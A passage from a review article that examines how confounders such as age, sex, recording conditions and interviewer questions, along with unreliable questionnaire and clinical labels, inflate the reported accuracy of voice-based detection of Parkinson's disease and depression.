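| 35 or under | 36 | 3,753 |
| 35 to 50 | 158 | 1,034 |
| 50 to 65 | 509 | 397 |
| Over 65 | 352 | 140 |
| Total | 1,055 | 5,324 |

Labeling everyone over 50 as having Parkinson's disease, without using the recordings, would correctly classify 861 of the 1,055 patients (82% sensitivity) and 4,787 of the 5,324 others (90% specificity). The accuracy would be 89% and Youden's J would be 0.72. Using the four age bands as a score gives an AUROC of 0.91.

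Deng and colleagues' deep voice network reached an AUROC of 0.83 on 2,729 participants who had completed voice, walking and tapping tests. The ages in that subgroup may be distributed differently, so this is not a strict comparison. But a network could score well in a sample like this one by estimating age from the voice, without detecting any disease.

Among people over 50, the age rule flags everyone, so its specificity is zero. Age is useful information in a general population because Parkinson's disease becomes more common with age. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, and a voice test has to provide information beyond that.

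Some evidence suggests that age does not explain all of the reported accuracy. Deng and colleagues' combined model of voice, walking and tapping had an AUROC of 0.944 overall and 0.885 among people over 45. However, patients had supplied an average of 40 tapping recordings each and controls only six, and the investigators scored each person by their highest result. The highest of 40 random scores tends to exceed the highest of six, so the larger number of recordings could also have helped to identify patients.

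In *PhoneMD*, Schwab and Karlen (2018) analysed 1,853 mPower participants aged 45 or over. A model given only age and sex had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.70 for one that combined voice, walking, tapping and memory tests over time. Combining age and sex with the phone tests gave 0.85, so the tests added information. Given only a voice recording of a single held vowel, a convolutional network reached 0.53 and a random forest with hand-crafted features 0.56, both barely above chance.

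*Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease* describes an experiment that varied the age gap between patients and controls. The investigators started with mPower patients and controls of similar age, then gradually replaced the youngest patients with older ones and the oldest controls with younger ones. Accuracy rose steadily as the average gap grew from zero to about 16 years, and rose again in a sample with a gap of 26.6 years. Older patients may also have more advanced disease, which could account for part of the rise. But the same pattern appears across published mPower studies. Those that equalise age rarely report accuracy above 72%, while most of the others report over 90%. One study that did not equalise age reached 96%, according to *A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease*.

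The shuffled-label test for speaker recognition has a variant for confounders. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, shuffled diagnoses only among people of the same sex and age group. This breaks the direct link between recording and disease but keeps the share of patients in each group. Any average AUROC above 0.5 then comes from age or sex, and a corrected score follows from

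corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − average AUROC after restricted shuffling) × *s*₁/*s*₂.

Here *s*₂ is the standard deviation of the AUROC under restricted shuffling, and *s*₁ is the standard deviation expected if labels move freely between groups. On mPower walking data, the observed AUROC was just above 0.81, but restricted shuffling still gave about 0.70. The corrected AUROC was about 0.66. The method can correct only for factors that investigators have recorded, and broad age groups leave some of the effect of age uncorrected.

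### Sex in DAIC-WOZ

In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of 44 women are depressed, compared with 14 of 63 men. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) tested whether a voice network relies on this difference. They rebuilt an early model by Ma and colleagues, which takes mel spectrograms as input, and trained it with and without balancing the data to include 14 people from each combination of sex and diagnosis. With balancing, macro-F1 on the 35 development interviews fell from 0.627 to 0.539. For networks that took raw audio, the change ranged from a gain of two points to a loss of three.

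Bailey and Plumbley conclude that the imbalance inflates results, but the development set is poorly suited to testing this because sex barely predicts depression in it. Seven of 19 women and 5 of 16 men are depressed, so labelling every woman depressed and every man not depressed gives a Youden's J of only 0.06. Much of the nine-point fall may therefore come from chance or from having fewer depressed women to train on. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports that about 30% of each sex is depressed in the official test set, so predicting depression from sex would not help there.

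### Predictions from silence and the first second

Studies record participants' age and sex, but often not differences in rooms and equipment. Investigators can look for these differences by giving a model recordings with the speech removed. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) took up this idea after other researchers had identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a widely used corpus.

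Of the five corpora tested, three (E-DAIC, NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL) concern depression or Parkinson's disease. TORGO has speakers with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, as well as controls. UCLASS has only people who stutter, so the task there was to tell whether a recording was made in a clinic or at University College London.

For each corpus, Jouaiti and Ma prepared three inputs: the first second of each recording, the full recording, and all the stretches that speech-detection software classified as non-speech, joined together. They described the sound with wav2vec 2.0 or one of two sets of hand-crafted features, then trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. About 80% of the speakers went into the training set and the other 20% into the test set. These are the weighted F1 scores with wav2vec 2.0, including those after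 software had removed background noise:

| Corpus | First second | Non-speech | Full recording | Non-speech, denoised | Full recording, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

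The UCLASS result is the easiest to interpret because the label is the recording site itself. The classifier identifies the site better from non-speech than from the full recording, so standard speech features can carry a lot of information about where a recording comes from.

On E-DAIC, the classifier did equally well with and without speech. In 84% of those recordings, the first second contains no detected speech, and in the rest it often contains the experimenter's voice. But weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by its size, can be high for a poor model when one class is much larger. Jouaiti and Ma count 209 of the 275 participants as not depressed. Labeling everyone not depressed would score 0.86 for the larger class and zero for the other, a weighted F1 of 0.66. (With the 86 depressed participants that Ishikawa and Duke counted, it would be 0.56.) The larger set of hand-crafted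 features scored 0.66 or 0.67 on all three inputs, no better than a constant answer by the first count. A score of 0.74 could come from a shortcut, but also from a classifier that has learned very little from any input.

On E-DAIC, the first second and the full recording gave the same score to two decimals in five of six comparisons, which covered the three feature sets with and without denoising. Such close agreement would be surprising even if both inputs contained the same cue, and an error in preparing the recordings could also explain it.

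The two groups in NeuroVoz are nearly equal in size, so class imbalance is not a concern. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.35, while a model given non-speech audio scored 0.65. Using only the first second is a weaker check here because 90% of the recordings contain speech in that second, and one second of a held vowel can carry real signs of Parkinson's disease. A model trained on the 88 eGeMAPS features from the first second scored 0.78 on full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma take this as evidence that the features represent speech poorly, but in NeuroVoz it could equally mean that one second of voice is enough.

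With wav2vec 2.0, MDVR-KCL shows little sign of a shortcut. The model scored 0.74 on the full recording but close to chance on non-speech (0.46) and on the first second (0.54), as expected if it relies on speech. With the larger set of hand-crafted features, however, the score on non-speech rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after denoising, while the score on the full recording fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

Such swings are not surprising, since a fifth of MDVR-KCL is only seven or eight people and a fifth of NeuroVoz is about 22. Classifying 14 of 22 people correctly gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 80%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Jouaiti and Ma used a single split for each corpus, so other test speakers might have given different results.

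Non-speech may also contain real signs of illness. Rusz and colleagues found weak in-breaths in younger Parkinson's patients, and depressed people may sigh or breathe differently. The detection software used a strict threshold for speech, so it could have labelled a faint voice or the quiet end of a word as silence. A good score from non-speech shows that a recording contains predictive information outside clear speech. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they neither identified the source of this information nor showed that models trained on full recordings depend on it.

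### The interviewer's questions

Depression interviews contain another possible shortcut, because the interviewer responds to what the participant says. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two text models on interviews from the DAIC-WOZ corpus, using only one speaker's words at a time. One model was a graph network that links words to the interviews they appear in, and the other was a transformer for long documents. They tested both on the corpus's 35 development interviews.

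| Words given to the model | Graph network, macro-F1 | Transformer, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's only | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interviewer's only | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Both, positive only if both versions agree | 0.90 | 0.79 |

An operator chooses what Ellie, the animated interviewer, says from a fixed set of 191 prompts. When a participant reports a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie follows up with questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The graph network relied mostly on these follow-up questions, which come in the second half of the interview. The transformer scored 0.84 when given only Ellie's words from the second half and 0.60 when given only those from the first.

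The graph network's scores differ only slightly, corresponding to 30, 31 and 32 correct answers out of 35. More importantly, a model can reach 0.88 without using a single word from the person it assesses. Ellie's questions do contain relevant information, since people with a history of treatment are more likely to be depressed now. But a screening test is meant for people with no diagnosis, and their interviews would lack this cue.

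*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to ANDROIDS and E-DAIC and added the official test sets. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Corpus and evaluation | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
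| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Transformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Transformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Transformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The test results do not support Watawana and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is consistent across corpora and models. On DAIC-WOZ, the transformer did much better with the participant's words than with the interviewer's. On E-DAIC, the graph network's F1 for the depressed class was 0.47 with the participant's words and 0.33 with the interviewer's. The graph network's score with the interviewer's words on DAIC-WOZ fell from 0.88 on the development set to 0.62 on the test set. The higher score was probably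 partly luck, because the investigators had chosen each model's settings on the development set.

The ANDROIDS result is the most striking because the interviewers in that corpus had instructions to say as little as possible. The graph network relied on prompts about family, work and the past week. Interviewers may have spoken differently to people they knew were patients, but the experiment did not test this. Transcription errors could also explain the result. Watawana and colleagues treated everything outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. One "interviewer" turn in an E-DAIC example reads "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech-recognition software tends to produce from silence or noise.

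All of this evidence comes from text, but a voice model could have the same problem if the interviewer's speech stays in the recording, since Ellie's prompts may sound much the same each time. Danylenko and Unold consider this plausible, though none of these studies tested it. Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers they reviewed, 28 included the interviewer's turns and another 17 were unclear on this. Removing those turns is simple in principle, but diarization errors can leave some in.

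### Matching and a common recording protocol

The most direct remedy is to choose controls who resemble the patients. This matching can work well for the factors it covers. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched their walking data by age and sex, restricted shuffling gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so there was no remaining sign of confounding by either factor.

Matching controls to patients shrinks the sample. *Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease* gives the example of men in their forties in mPower. There were 208 controls and 52 patients, so matching discarded three-quarters of the controls. Statistical adjustment keeps more of the data but is less reliable. One method gives more weight to people who are unusual for their group, such as older controls, and another subtracts the estimated effect of age from each feature. In *Causality-based tests to detect the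 influence of confounders* (2019), weighting removed only part of the effect of age in mPower, and subtraction did not stop the classifier from learning age.

Loose matching can leave differences between patients and controls. *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks identify Parkinson's disease from spectrogram images* restricts mPower to people between 50 and 70, but the patients could still be older than the controls within that range. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to detect Parkinson's disease from mPower walking data. Age and sex alone gave an AUROC of 0.627, even with age-matched controls. Only two of the 36 entries were significantly better than that, although the best reached 0.868. Some recent studies do not match patients and controls at all. *Dynamic Assessment of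 Fine Motor Control and Vocalization in Parkinson Disease*, which tests a smartphone app, lists poor matching by age and sex among its limitations.

Matching also misses differences that investigators did not think to match. The patients and controls in ANDROIDS were similar in age, sex and education, yet they could be distinguished almost perfectly by what the interviewer said.

If everyone is recorded with the same microphone in the same room, a model can't use differences in equipment or room to infer the diagnosis. It can still use differences between the people themselves, such as age. The NeuroVoz corpus has one headset microphone and one recording procedure, but its patients have an average age of 71.5 and its controls 64.0, according to Li, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features*. A protocol also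 has to control the order of recording. If a team records all the patients in spring and all the controls in autumn, a change in the microphone's settings over the summer will correlate with the diagnosis.

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of age by scaling each voice feature within groups of similar age and the same sex, so that each value shows how a speaker compares with others in the group. This helps if every group contains enough healthy people to show what is normal. Where nearly all the oldest speakers are patients, the typical voice in their group is a patient's, and scaling may remove signs of the disease along with those of age.

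### Baselines without speech or without disease

Investigators can also measure how accurate a shortcut alone would be, without changing the data. A demographics-only baseline predicts the diagnosis from age, sex and similar facts. It takes almost no extra work, and comparing the full model with it shows how much the recordings add, as in *PhoneMD*.

Simple questions can also serve as a baseline for voice models. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) compared audio models with symptom checkers and found no improvement over the checkers. Voice screening for depression needs a similar comparison, because a short questionnaire is already available.

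A silence-only baseline can detect undocumented cues from rooms and equipment. A high score is a reason to investigate, starting with whether the "silence" contains breathing or faint speech. A low score is only partly reassuring, because some cues occur only when a person speaks. For example, a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes the sound of every "s", and a room's echo is audible only when someone speaks. Silence also carries little information about age or accent. A study therefore needs both baselines, because they cover different confounders.

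### Changing the sound or the training

Software can remove some cues from existing recordings. Loudness normalisation brings all recordings to the same average level, so that distance from the microphone matters less. Jouaiti and Ma tried it on TORGO after finding that loudness features had the most influence on their classifier. The classifier then relied on other features, and its weighted F1 was 0.83 on full recordings, against 0.82 before, and 0.92 on non-speech. Loudness was evidently not the only cue. In Parkinson's disease, normalisation also hides a symptom, because patients may have quiet voices.

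Denoising gave mixed results. On NeuroVoz, with the two hand-crafted feature sets, it cut the scores from non-speech from 0.71 to 0.54 and from 0.68 to 0.48, while the scores from full recordings changed by no more than four points. This should happen if background noise differs between the groups but the speech also contains signs of the disease. With wav2vec 2.0, however, the non-speech score fell by only three points. On MDVR-KCL, one non-speech score rose by 35 points. Denoising software also leaves its own traces, which may differ between quiet and noisy recordings and so replace one cue with another.

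Adversarial training, which Yeh and colleagues used against speaker identity, can also target age, sex or microphone. It requires a label for each confounder, so it cannot remove one that was not recorded. It can also leave some usable information about the confounder, as it did with speaker identity.

Software cannot correct a corpus in which the confounder and the disease coincide completely. If all patients are recorded in a clinic and all controls at home, a model trained to ignore the recording location also learns to ignore the disease. Separating the two requires new recordings of patients at home and controls in the clinic.

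## What the labels mean and whether the signal is specific

Even with perfectly matched groups and identical recording conditions, a network's accuracy would only measure its agreement with the labels, which come from a questionnaire or a doctor's judgement and are sometimes wrong. It would also only show that the network can tell ill people from healthy ones, whereas clinicians have to tell one illness from another.

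### Questionnaire labels for depression

The labels in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that takes a few minutes to fill in. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would reproduce the questionnaire's result. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from these corpora or related ones.

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the PHQ-9 agrees with diagnostic interviews. It pooled individual records from 100 studies, covering 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. It excluded people from psychiatric settings and those already known to have depressive symptoms.

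The main comparison was with semi-structured interviews, in which a trained clinician follows a guide but uses clinical judgement. Against these, a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (82% to 87%). Against fully structured interviews, which need no clinical judgement and which lay interviewers can conduct, specificity was similar, but sensitivity was typically about 21 percentage points lower. The questionnaire's measured accuracy therefore depends on the kind of interview used as the standard.

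These figures give a rough idea of how many DAIC-WOZ labels are wrong. If *p* is the share of people with major depression, the share who score 10 or more is

*q* = 0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*).

In DAIC-WOZ, 56 of 189 participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so *q* is 0.30 and *p* is 0.21, which means about 40 people would have major depression. About 34 of them would be among the 56 labelled depressed and six among the 133 labelled not depressed. The other 22 people labelled depressed would not have major depression, although many of them may have troubling symptoms. This estimate assumes that the PHQ-8 works as well in DAIC-WOZ as the PHQ-9 did in the pooled studies.

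The questionnaire's errors combine with those of the model. If the model's mistakes about the questionnaire result are unrelated to the true diagnosis, the values of Youden's J multiply:

*J*(model against interview) = *J*(questionnaire against interview) × *J*(model against questionnaire).

The questionnaire's J is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. A model that matches the questionnaire with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a J of 0.60. Its J for major depression would be 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 71% each. The model could do better if the voice reflects the illness more directly than the questionnaire does, because it could then correctly classify some people whom the questionnaire misclassifies. But a test against questionnaire labels would count each of those correct answers as an error.

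The cut-off also gives opposite labels to people with nearly the same score. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which uses the same 100 studies, people with major depression had a median score of 13, and a quarter scored 9 or less. The best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across studies. Small samples probably explain part of this range, since half the studies had 28 cases or fewer.

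Hamza-Cherif and Settouti report that 20 of the 275 records in E-DAIC are officially labelled "not depressed" despite a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. Studies of E-DAIC can therefore differ on which participants they count as depressed, which probably explains why Jouaiti and Ma's count implies 66 depressed participants while Ishikawa and Duke count 86. A model that correctly identified whether each participant scored 10 or more would be only 93% accurate against the official labels.

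Some corpora use clinicians' ratings, which also require a cut-off. PDCH, a Chinese corpus of clinical consultations, has scores on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Ishikawa and Duke labelled its participants in three ways, with cut-offs of 8, 17 and 24. A person who scores 12 is depressed only by the first definition. Models trained on different corpora may therefore have learned to find different groups of people.

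### What participants say about their symptoms

An interview about someone's life and mood contains much of the information that the PHQ-8 collects. Ishikawa and Duke gave a general-purpose language model the E-DAIC transcripts and asked it to estimate each participant's answers to the eight items. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.825 without any training on the corpus, compared with 0.647 for a text network that was trained on it. The language model's input also included the interviewer's questions, which may have helped.

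Ishikawa and Duke then tested whether text and voice models respond to talk about symptoms. A second language model rated each stretch of a participant's speech from 0 (no sign of depression) to 3 (strong and direct signs). They used these ratings to build one symptom-dense and one symptom-light passage for each participant, each at least ten seconds long. Comparing two passages from the same person controls for differences between people, such as age or accent.

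The text model's depression score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.42 higher for the symptom-dense passages. The voice model's score changed by an average of only −0.004. The pattern was the same with all five random seeds. In the 132 participants for whom both models could be compared, the text score rose by 0.41 more than the voice score.

The text model also gave people without depression higher scores when they spoke about things such as poor sleep or low mood. The text score rose by an average of 0.422 across all 275 people in E-DAIC, 86 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Even if the text scores of those 86 had all risen from 0 to 1, the average rise among the other 189 would have been (0.422 × 275 − 86)/189 = 0.16.

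What people say about their symptoms is legitimate evidence, and a doctor would consider it too. But a model that relies on it works much like a spoken questionnaire and may do badly when the conversation doesn't cover symptoms. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms or don't recognise them. When a system combines voice and text, its accuracy is weak evidence of how much the voice contributes.

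The flat voice score is harder to interpret. The score would stay steady across topics if the model detected a lasting change in a depressed person's voice, which would be an advantage over text, but also if it detected nothing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases because it measured changes in scores, not accuracy. The exact size of the text effect depends on the ratings, which came from a language model, not clinicians.

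### Clinical diagnosis of Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's corpora mostly rely on a doctor's diagnosis, which only an examination of the brain after death can confirm. Pathologists look for the loss of dopamine-producing cells and for Lewy bodies, which are clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein. Marsili, Rizzo and Colosimo (2018), in *Diagnostic Criteria for Parkinson's Disease*, note that in early autopsy studies up to a quarter of patients diagnosed with Parkinson's turned out to have had another disease.

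Recent studies report higher diagnostic accuracy. In *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders*, autopsy found Lewy body disease in 90.4% of people diagnosed with Parkinson's disease without dementia. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis*, a British study covering five decades, reports 91% accuracy, 99% sensitivity and 86% specificity. These figures mostly describe people whom doctors had observed for years.

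Accuracy is lower early in the disease. *Low clinical diagnostic accuracy of early vs advanced Parkinson disease* (2014) reports the following results against autopsy:

| Patients diagnosed with Parkinson's disease | Accuracy of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Untreated, or no clear response to medication | 26% |
| Response to medication, ill for less than five years | 53% |
| Response to medication, ill for longer | Over 85% |

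The 53% figure may be too low for ordinary patients. Atypical parkinsonism shortens life more than Parkinson's disease does, so people who reach autopsy within five years of falling ill will include an unusually large share of atypical cases. In an earlier version of the global cohort paper, patients with the atypical diseases had been ill for less time when they died. *Clinical Diagnostic Accuracy of Early/Advanced Parkinson Disease* (2021), an update of the 2014 study, found that a diagnosis of probable Parkinson's disease at the first visit had a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 86.0%. It still advises caution about studies of early disease that lack autopsy confirmation.

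Diagnoses also change while patients are alive. *Confirming Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* cites a study in which a third of diagnoses changed within a median of 29 months, and a meta-analysis in which specialists were right 80% of the time at the first assessment and 84% after follow-up. Outside specialist clinics, the error rate can be much higher. The scoping review *Parkinson's disease* describes a study of 402 people in South Wales taking medicines for the disease. Only 53% had probable Parkinson's disease, while 29% had essential tremor, a common condition that causes shaking. Labels in mPower, where volunteers reported their own diagnoses, may contain more of these errors than labels from a specialist clinic.

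Errors in the labels affect how to interpret very high accuracy. If five of the 50 patients in PC-GITA had another disease, a model that detected only Parkinson's disease would flag the other 45, and its measured sensitivity would be 90%. A model with a measured sensitivity of 100% would also have flagged the five misdiagnosed patients, so it would have to be using something all 50 have in common, such as general slowness of movement or a cue from the recording.

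Two tests can make Parkinson's disease labels more reliable. Dopamine transporter imaging uses a radioactive tracer to show how many dopamine nerve endings remain in the brain. It helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from essential tremor, in which these endings survive, but is less useful for distinguishing it from atypical parkinsonism, which usually destroys them too. Alpha-synuclein seed amplification assays detect misfolded protein, usually in spinal fluid. Most people with Parkinson's disease test positive, but so do most people with dementia with Lewy bodies, a related illness. The main voice corpora use neither test as their reference standard, so researchers cannot check their labels against biological evidence of the disease.

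### Parkinson's disease and dementia

Even with correct labels, a model trained on patients and healthy controls may learn only what ill people have in common. Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* with nine pretrained speech models, including wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, and with the hand-crafted eGeMAPS features. They froze the speech models and trained a linear classifier on top of each.

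The training recordings came from Spanish, German and Czech corpora, each with equal numbers of patients and controls. Speakers held a vowel, repeated syllables and read aloud. The Spanish patients had been diagnosed almost 11 years earlier on average and the German patients about seven months earlier, so the German labels are probably less reliable.

A speech model has many layers, and each represents the sound differently. For each corpus and task, Kopar and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest balanced accuracy in cross-validation. The chosen layer varied greatly. In one large model, WavLM, the best layer for syllable repetition was layer 24 for German, 22 for Czech and 1 for Spanish. If the models represented signs of Parkinson's disease in the same way in every corpus, the best layers should have been more alike.

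They then tested the classifiers on recordings that differed more and more from the training data. The table shows the average change in balanced accuracy from the cross-validation result, with the standard deviation across models, tasks and corpora.

| Test recordings | Change in percentage points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Second recordings of the same test speakers from the same session | −1.9 | 4.5 |
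| Different Spanish speakers under different recording conditions | −12.5 | 14.3 |
| Speakers from a corpus in another language | −16.3 | 10.6 |

The loss on second recordings was small overall but varied by task. Results were stable for reading and syllable repetition, but fell about four points for held vowels. The second comparison used Spanish recordings from 40 people in a noisier setting. Classifiers trained on clean speech and tested on noisy speech lost 19.1 points for syllables and 16.3 for reading, while those trained on noisy speech and tested on clean speech lost only 8.1 and 6.6. Classifiers using eGeMAPS features lost the most, 32.4 points on average. Their largest loss was 59 points, so their balanced accuracy in that case was at most 41%, worse than guessing.

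Speech models pretrained on many languages had no consistent advantage in the third comparison. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of language, because the corpora also differed in equipment, patients and recruitment. Choosing the best of up to 25 layers on small corpora may also have inflated the cross-validation results somewhat, which would explain part of each drop in performance.

Kopar and colleagues tested specificity using data from TREND, a German study of older people. Their sample had 18 people with Parkinson's disease and 36 with dementia, and each group had an equal number of healthy controls. The recordings came from tests of memory, language and other mental abilities. Kopar and colleagues tried 540 combinations of speech representation, training corpus, training task and TREND task. Only nine separated Parkinson's patients from their controls with both a balanced accuracy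 and an AUROC above 0.6, and the best balanced accuracy was 0.67.

In all nine cases, people with dementia received scores similar to those of Parkinson's patients. The best classifier trained on German speech distinguished each patient group from its controls, but not the two patient groups from each other. The classifiers were trained only on Parkinson's patients and healthy people, which probably explains the similar scores, since training never penalized them for flagging people with another disease.

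This test is limited, however, because the classifiers may have reached their accuracy on Parkinson's disease by chance. With 36 people, guessing would classify at least 24 (67%) correctly about 3% of the time, so about 18 of 540 independent attempts would do this well by luck. The attempts were not independent, but the evidence that any of these classifiers detects Parkinson's disease in TREND is still weak. A classifier that barely detects the disease is unlikely to distinguish it from dementia. Selecting the best results is less likely to explain why dementia patients scored higher than their controls, because the investigators chose the nine cases by their results on Parkinson's disease.

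Cognitive decline common to both diseases may also explain the similar scores. The recordings came from cognitive tests, on which the Parkinson's patients averaged a total of 74.9 points, against 84.6 for their controls. A syllable task might have revealed the difference in movement between the two diseases.

Age, sex and education alone distinguished Parkinson's disease from dementia with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75. After Kopar and colleagues adjusted the speech scores for these factors, the scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 runs from about 0.34 to 0.66, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Kopar and colleagues therefore report a lack of evidence that the signal is specific, rather than evidence that it is not.

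### Depression, Parkinson's disease and voice disorders

A more direct approach is to train a network on several illnesses at once. *Separation of Several Illnesses Using Correlation Structures with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jenei, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) did this with 546 recordings of Hungarian speakers reading the same fable. The speakers were healthy people and patients with depression, Parkinson's disease or a voice disorder. The voice disorders were either organic, meaning hoarseness caused by physical damage such as a tumour or paralysis, or functional, meaning doctors find no physical cause.

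The network's input was a picture of how strongly 14 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients vary together over time. These are the results of the first version, in which each recording took a turn as the test case:

| True group | Healthy | Depression | Functional disorder | Organic disorder | Parkinson's | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (140) | 103 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 74% |
| Depression (91) | 26 | 35 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 38% |
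| Functional disorder (68) | 26 | 1 | 7 | 30 | 4 | 10% |
| Organic disorder (167) | 30 | 3 | 5 | 118 | 11 | 71% |
| Parkinson's (80) | 9 | 7 | 0 | 22 | 42 | 53% |

The network misclassified 36 recordings as Parkinson's disease, and 27 of them came from people with another illness. A study with only healthy controls would have found just the other nine errors. It would have reported a specificity of 94% and would not have shown that the network also mistakes depression and hoarseness for Parkinson's disease.

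The overall accuracy of this version was 55.9%. Tuning raised it to 64.3%, and merging the two kinds of voice disorder into one group raised it to 74.9%. Always choosing the largest group would have given 31% with five groups and 43% with four, so the network had learned a good deal. But Jenei and colleagues tuned it on the same recordings they used for testing, so the 64.3% and 74.9% figures are optimistic. An earlier study by members of the same team used about 270 hand-crafted measurements and reached 86.6% with four groups, so the network's input may partly limit its accuracy.

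The separation may also partly reflect differences other than illness. Depressed participants were about 25 years younger on average than those with Parkinson's disease, and the voice patients came from a different hospital. The task was also easier than a doctor's in one respect, because Jenei and colleagues excluded people with other illnesses that affect speech, while real patients often have more than one.

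### Depression in people with Parkinson's disease

About a third of people with Parkinson's disease also have depression, according to research cited by Ruvolo and colleagues. A test that chooses between the two conditions can't classify these patients correctly, and a voice test for depression has to work on speech that Parkinson's disease has already changed.

Özkanca, Öztürk and colleagues (2019), in *Depression screening from voice samples of patients affected by parkinson’s disease*, analysed recordings from 921 patients who had stated whether they felt depressed. Their models reached an accuracy of up to 77% using voice and the severity of Parkinson's disease. If a third of the patients felt depressed, labelling everyone "not depressed" would be right 67% of the time. Depression and severity had a correlation of 0.39, so a model can predict depression to some extent by judging how advanced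 the disease is. That would not help a doctor tell which patients at the same stage of the disease are depressed.

Pretrained speech models did poorly in a smaller study. *On Detection of Depression in Parkinson's Disease Patients' Speech* (Purohit, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2025) used monologues by 59 Colombian patients. It counted 24 of them as depressed because they scored above 0 on a single item of the Parkinson's rating scale, scored from 0 to 4. This is a much looser definition than a PHQ-8 score of 10.

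| Input | Macro-F1 | Depressed patients found |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 0.45 | 12% |
| Multilingual XLSR, frozen | 0.40 | 8% |
| All 6,373 hand-crafted features | 0.43 | 28% |
| 186 selected hand-crafted features | 0.78 | 76% |

Labelling everyone "not depressed" would give a macro-F1 of 0.37, so the pretrained models had learned almost nothing useful. The comparison with hand-crafted features was not quite fair, because the classifiers for the speech models were trained on 35 patients at a time and those for the hand-crafted features on 58. Purohit and colleagues also tried several thresholds for selecting features and kept the one that gave the best accuracy, which may have inflated the figure of 0.78.

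The features most useful for detecting depression in Parkinson's patients differed from those in DAIC-WOZ. Ruvolo and colleagues ranked the ten features that most influenced each classifier. In DAIC-WOZ, six of the ten described the vibration of the vocal folds, such as pitch and the irregularities between successive vibrations. Among the Parkinson's patients, only one did, and most of the others described loudness or the overall spectrum. Parkinson's disease disturbs the vibration of the vocal folds, which may hide the signs of depression in those features. The two corpora also differ in language and task, so the contrast may not be due to Parkinson's disease alone. Still, developers cannot assume that a depression model trained on the general population will work for these patients.

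### Early Parkinson's disease

Neurologists can usually recognise advanced Parkinson's disease without a voice test. A test would be more useful early on, when speech signs are weaker and labels less certain. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) sets up a common evaluation for this stage, which it defines as Hoehn and Yahr stage 2 or lower and no more than five years since diagnosis. Among the corpora open to researchers, only PC-GITA and NeuroVoz had enough clinical information to apply this definition.

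The test has five speaker-independent parts, each with six early-stage patients and six healthy controls, for 30 patients in all. Zhong and colleagues ran three recent networks with five random seeds each. The table gives the AUROC of the best network for each task and corpus when training included patients at all stages.

| Task | PC-GITA | NeuroVoz |
|---|---|---|
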